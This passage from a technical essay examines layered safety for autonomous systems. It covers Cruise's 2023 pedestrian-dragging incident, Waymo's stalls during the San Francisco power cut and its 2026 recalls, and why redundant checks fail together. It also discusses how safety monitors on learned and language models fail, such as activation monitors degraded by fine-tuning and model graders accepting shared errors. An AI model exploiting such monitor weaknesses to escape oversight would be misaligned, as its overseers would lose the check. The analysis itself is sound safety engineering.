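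| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead of the robotaxi |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, while the robotaxi keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
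| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| By about 5 | Remote staff connect to the vehicle |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that last chance to brake. The software tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian and predicted paths consistent with a collision between them,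 but it planned only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path.

Koopman argues that a collision in the next lane should have been a warning. Koopman also notes that the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to take care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If a hand-written rule requiring this had overridden the prediction, the robotaxi would have been moving more slowly when she fell in front of it, but whether this would have prevented the impact is speculation.

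A simpler check triggered the braking that did occur. The software was losing track of the pedestrian but still detected occupied space ahead, which it treated as a possible person. Like the obstacle detector in Perception Simplex, this check did not need to identify what was in the way.

After the impact, the software had to choose between staying still and pulling over out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software had trouble classifying the pedestrian, but this did not affect the choice because it treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian. However, it also misjudged her position, because the robotaxi's body hid most of her from the LiDAR, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software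 therefore inferred a side impact and chose to pull over.

A map error then set the vehicle in motion. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over procedure would have allowed it to stop, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software looked for another place to stop. A correct map would probably have kept the vehicle still despite the misjudged impact, although nobody appears to have tested this.

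Nothing in the pull-over procedure detected the person under the vehicle. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. The dragging ended only because a fault monitor detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others. Otherwise, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres). The monitor checked for vehicle faults, so its response was partly luck.

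Cruise had assumed that pulling over suited the situation. Engineers call the intended end state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The kerbside may have been a suitable recovery set for fallback planning, but the route to it was unsafe.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It found that pulling over had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the manoeuvre when the two first met. The federal regulator, NHTSA, was also investigating other reports of Cruise vehicles coming too close to pedestrians. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed still.

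That update corrects the response to this kind of collision, but a broader rule would also cover other mistakes about where a person is. Koopman suggests that no vehicle should move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who may be underneath. Under this rule, the vehicle would stay still when the details of the impact were uncertain, instead of manoeuvring on the basis of a wrong estimate. However, more vehicles would block traffic after minor collisions. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced Cruise's choice to move quickly.

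Requiring the robotaxi to wait for permission from remote staff before moving again could also have helped. It started moving after a twentieth of a second, while staff took up to about five seconds to connect. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Staff would probably have refused permission, although their video was slightly delayed and nobody can know what they would have decided. This approach also works only if staff are available.

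### Waymo's fleet at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of the city's traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday, but requests for confirmation rose sharply and staff could not answer them quickly enough. Some cars waited, which added to congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic.

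Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The threshold for asking could be sensible for each car, since one request causes only a short delay, and still be unsuitable for the fleet, because requests from many cars at once can overwhelm the staff who answer them.

This can happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each car may still ask for help at a dark light no more often than its designers expected. The error is assuming that cars will meet dark lights at different times.

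Stopping to wait is also a less suitable fallback when many cars do it. One stopped car delays the traffic behind it, but cars stopped at several junctions can trap one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats every car as independent. A car at the back of the queue could receive permission to go and still be unable to move.

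The power cut also affected mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that after an earthquake or fire, hundreds of immobile robotaxis could block streets that emergency services need. Waymo attributes its delays to the backlog of requests and does not mention lost connections. Hiring more remote staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car that has lost its connection to them.

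As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service and told the fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in waves. This second fallback applied to the whole fleet and, unlike the individual stops, accounted for the cars sharing the streets. Friedman (2025), in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*, reported that service resumed the next afternoon.

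By early January 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo was updating its fleet with information about regional power cuts. A car with this information can treat a dark traffic light as part of a known outage and cross more decisively. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for the emergency services. The software change should reduce the number of requests, but only if the outage information is correct and reaches the cars. Waymo has not said how many requests the cars made that day, how long they waited or how many cars got stuck, so outsiders cannot estimate how much the change would have helped.

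Another option would be a time limit, so that a car that received no answer within 30 seconds, for example, could proceed as it would at a four-way stop or move to the side of the road. This would work without a connection, but it would also remove a check when conditions were unusual. Waiting adds little safety if remote staff almost always approve the car's proposed action, but if they often reject it, a time limit could reduce congestion and cause collisions.

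### Closed lanes and police signals in 2026

As Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting unexpected situations they had no script to handle, The Star reported in August 2026 in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*.

Some of these situations involved roadworks. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the June recall came after several vehicles drove past ramp closure signs and into the zones. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

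Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Both recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the second concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

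The cars stopped too readily in the power cut, but in these cases they kept moving when they should have stopped. A closed lane may be empty and wide enough for a car, so a check of distances and road edges could approve a path through it. Any claim that Waymo's validation layer made this mistake would be speculation. A rule against entering closed lanes would help only if the car recognised the closure, and a monitor calibrated on open roads might not flag a row of familiar traffic cones.

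The hand-signal recall also matters for the power-cut fix, because when traffic lights fail, police may direct traffic at some junctions while drivers take turns at others. Software that makes cars cross dark junctions more decisively could make matters worse if the cars fail to obey an officer there. An officer's signal would therefore have to override both the four-way-stop rule and the information about the outage, and Waymo would need to test the hand-signal and power-cut updates together.

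## How likely two safety layers are to fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of two safety layers gives the rate at which both fail only if the failures are independent. Suppose one layer fails on one demand in 1,000 and the other on one in 100, where a demand is an occasion on which a layer has to act correctly. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on one demand in 100,000.

Even a small correlation makes this estimate far too low. The probability that both fail is

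p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities and ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.1, both layers fail on about 3.2 demands in 10,000, which is 32 times the independent figure. The second layer then fails in about a third of the cases in which the first one does. With these failure rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.31, at which point the second layer fails every time the first does.

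### Difficult demands

Two layers can fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose 1% of demands come in heavy rain at night. The first layer fails on 10% of those demands and never otherwise, while the second fails on half of them and on about 0.5% of the rest. Their overall failure rates are still one in 1,000 and one in 100. But even if their failures are independent in those conditions, both layers fail on 5 demands in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 50%). The fault graph in Synergistic Simplex would not show this risk, because it traces faults that pass from one function to another.

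Separately written programs can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a classic experiment in which different versions of a program failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault caused most of these shared failures. Later research identified gaps and ambiguities in specifications as another important cause.

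A second version can still help considerably, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. But it is hard to calculate how much it helps in a particular system, because this depends on how far the same demands are difficult for both versions, which engineers rarely know.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is justified. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One consists of about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to claim that it has none.

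They call the simple channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel has no design fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Leaving hardware breakdowns aside, the probability that both channels fail is at most pA × pB. The proof has three steps:

1. Both channels can fail only if the complex one fails on this demand and the simple one is imperfect.
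2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple channel is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that it has a fault somewhere therefore gives no information about whether this demand is difficult for the complex channel. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

The third step does not work for two failure rates. If the simple channel fails on a demand, that demand is probably difficult, so the complex channel is more likely to fail on it too.

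In the opening example, one in 100,000 is therefore a valid upper limit if the one in 100 is the probability that a simple channel is imperfect, but not if it is the channel's failure rate. A rule envelope around a learned driver can fit this analysis, because engineers may be able to verify a braking check completely. A learned monitor is certain to make some errors, so engineers cannot use its missed detection rate as pB.

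The value of pB is a judgement based on evidence such as formal proofs and the simplicity of the design. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. Assessors may also worry that the designers of both channels misunderstood the same requirement. To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels:

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

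If C is one in 100,000, the limit in the example doubles to two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, address the same dependence between assessors' beliefs. They multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be at least 85% confident that their product is below one in 100 million. This holds even if the doubts are related, because the chance that either claim is wrong is at most 15% (5% + 10%).

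For a machine that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby replace pA with the primary controller's failure rate per hour and add the failure rate of any parts the channels share. If the controller fails once in 10,000 hours and its check has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two gives one failure in 10 million hours. A shared sensor that failed dangerously once in a million hours would cause ten times as many. Extra sensors do not always solve this problem. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines it, and calibration faults can make objects appear in the wrong place while every sensor appears healthy.

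### Monitors that act wrongly

A missed detection causes harm only when the primary controller also fails, but a false alarm can cause harm at any time, so a more reliable primary controller does not reduce the risk from false alarms. Leaving aside shared parts, Littlewood and Rushby put an upper bound on the rate of false alarms: the probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause them, multiplied by the false alarm rate if it does. When a false alarm could be disastrous, the probability of such a fault may have to be as low as one in a million. If tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise false alarms, one in 1,000 may be enough.

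A monitor without faults can also act wrongly if its designers chose the wrong property to check. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled several times. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, as specified, and the main cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to regain control.

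Suppressing alarms is risky too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of two fuel computers was in charge, and a fault kept its correct commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

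### Hazards missing from the specification

A rule envelope can satisfy its specification perfectly even when the specification omits a hazard. Littlewood and Rushby treat such omissions separately from perfection, because how well a checked property matches the real danger varies from one demand to the next. The independence argument therefore does not cover these omissions.

Splitting the failure probability shows how much this matters. If q is the share of demands outside the specification and u is the probability that the system fails on such a demand, the total is at most

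(1 − q) × pA × pB + q × u.

In the invented example below, one demand in 1,000 is outside the specification. The learned driver fails on 10% of those demands, and the rule gives no protection. Inside the specification, pA is one in 1,000 and pB is one in 100.

| Change | Failures inside the specification, per million demands | Failures outside it, per million demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 110 |
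| pB falls to one in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| A learned monitor prevents half of the failures outside | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| New, equally reliable rules cover nine-tenths of the demands outside | 11 | 10 | 21 |

Making the proof a hundred times less likely to be wrong reduces the total by only 9%. New rules help most in this example, but engineers may think of them only after an incident such as the Cruise crash.

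Engineers also cannot know q or u in advance. The learned monitor may do worse than assumed in the table, because events too unusual for the rule writers to consider are probably also rare in the monitor's training data.

### Learning to detect the unfamiliar

A learned monitor would be most useful if it could recognise any abnormal situation after training only on normal ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether this is possible. They extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

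They call detection learnable if one training method works for every combination of normal and abnormal data under consideration. Working means that

expected error after n normal examples − lowest achievable error ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

If any combination of normal and abnormal data is possible, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases, because the two may overlap. For example, a detector might have only fog to go on, and fog might appear in 10% of normal scenes and 50% of dangerous ones. Treating fog as normal produces fewer errors if 1% of all scenes are dangerous, but raising an alarm produces fewer if half are. The normal training data are the same in both cases, so the detector cannot learn from them which policy is right.

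Even if normal and abnormal inputs never overlap, a finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be either. Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, detection is still not learnable if the detector comes from a family of limited complexity and can accept infinitely many inputs as normal. For standard fully connected neural networks, it is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help much in practice.

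Detection can become learnable if engineers restrict which distributions of data may occur. Fang and colleagues show that, when there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal data, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can come as close as desired to the lowest error on both the normal data and every abnormal distribution under consideration. Their theory supports detection when abnormal images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

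Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that detection is learnable if every abnormal input is more than a known distance from every normal one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a stored normal example and raise an alarm for everything else. It never misses an abnormal input, and false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. They also confirm that ruling out overlap alone is not enough, even if the method can use as many examples as it needs.

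The language-model drone's detector also compares new scenes with stored ones, but its threshold is a percentile of past scores, not a known minimum distance. A burning landing pad may look very different from every stored scene, but a pad covered in thin ice may look much like one of them.

These theorems are compatible with the taxiing aircraft's calibrated limit on missed detections, which covers only faults that are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

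### Errors that different models share

Adding a second learned model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that different types of model trained on the same data made positively correlated errors.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models on questions about images. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family, such as different versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.53 between families. Two models that each answer 20% of questions wrongly would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.53 raises this to about 12%, and 0.67 to about 15%. Choosing a model from another family therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models together were worth about three independent voters.

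Using more accurate models may not make two layers less likely to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

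Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. A vision-language model that checks another model's driving plan could make the same mistake.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), vision-language models answered a path-following test with sequences of colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

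Some measured correlations overstate how likely two layers are to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the models forecast the same events, so an unpredictable outcome pushes all their errors in the same direction. None of these figures can simply be applied to a car, whose cameras and tasks are different.

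Engineers can instead measure how much failures overlap in their own system. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) does this for object detectors in a driving simulator. If both detectors find the first of three objects, only one detector finds the second, and neither finds the third, voting can recover at most two, because no voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses.

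### Retraining the primary controller

Improving the primary controller can make a monitor less effective. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested a learned driver at five stages of training in 2,400 simulated scenarios. A hand-written monitor used LiDAR to trigger emergency braking. The monitor's coverage is the share of the driver's crashes that it prevented.

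| Traffic | Stage of training | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, further training reduced the driver's crash rate without the monitor by 26% but increased its crash rate with the monitor by 18%. The driver had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were ones the monitor handled badly. Further training would not reduce a rule's coverage within its specification if the rule worked perfectly there.

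Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment proves that this can happen but does not estimate how often it does. Their simulated cars were extremely unsafe, and the tests excluded crashes that the monitor itself might cause.

Retraining a model can also weaken a monitor that reads its internal state, because the same information may then be represented differently. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained small classifiers on two language models to flag content such as harmful requests or personal data, then updated the models without changing the classifiers. Accuracy dropped substantially in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning (further training), depending on the method, but in only 1% to 3% after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely.

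In a follow-up test, mapping the updated model's internal states back to those of the old model fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, without new labelled examples. The driving monitor by Marques and colleagues uses a similar classifier on a vision-language model, so engineers would need to recheck the monitor after fine-tuning that model.

### What failure-free tests can show

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

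It takes about 3,000 failure-free trials to show that one layer in the opening example fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and about 300 to show that the other fails at most once in 100. Showing directly that they fail together at most once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 trials without a joint failure. About 9,200 such trials would rule out a joint failure rate of 3.2 in 10,000, which is the rate that results from a correlation of 0.1. Showing that a system meets the aviation target of one failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure.

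Unlike a proof about specified hazards, such a test covers failures that nobody foresaw. But the trials must contain the same mix of conditions as real use, which a simulator cannot provide if it leaves out hazards that nobody thought to model. The testers must also recognise every failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider this kind of evidence credible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, and demonstrating a rate that low takes about 30,000 trials.

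The test also provides little evidence about rare conditions. If one demand in 1,000 is outside the specification, 30,000 trials contain only about 30 such demands. Even if the system handles all of them correctly, it could still fail on almost 10% of such demands in service.

Combining tests with proof reduces the number of trials needed to estimate how often both layers fail together. About 3,000 failure-free trials show with 95% confidence that the primary controller's failure rate is at most one in 1,000. If a verified rule has at most a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the rate at which both layers fail together is at most one in 100,000, apart from faults common to both. This works only for hazards inside the specification. For other hazards, engineers have to test the complete system in trials that happen to include them, and repeat those trials after retraining the primary controller.
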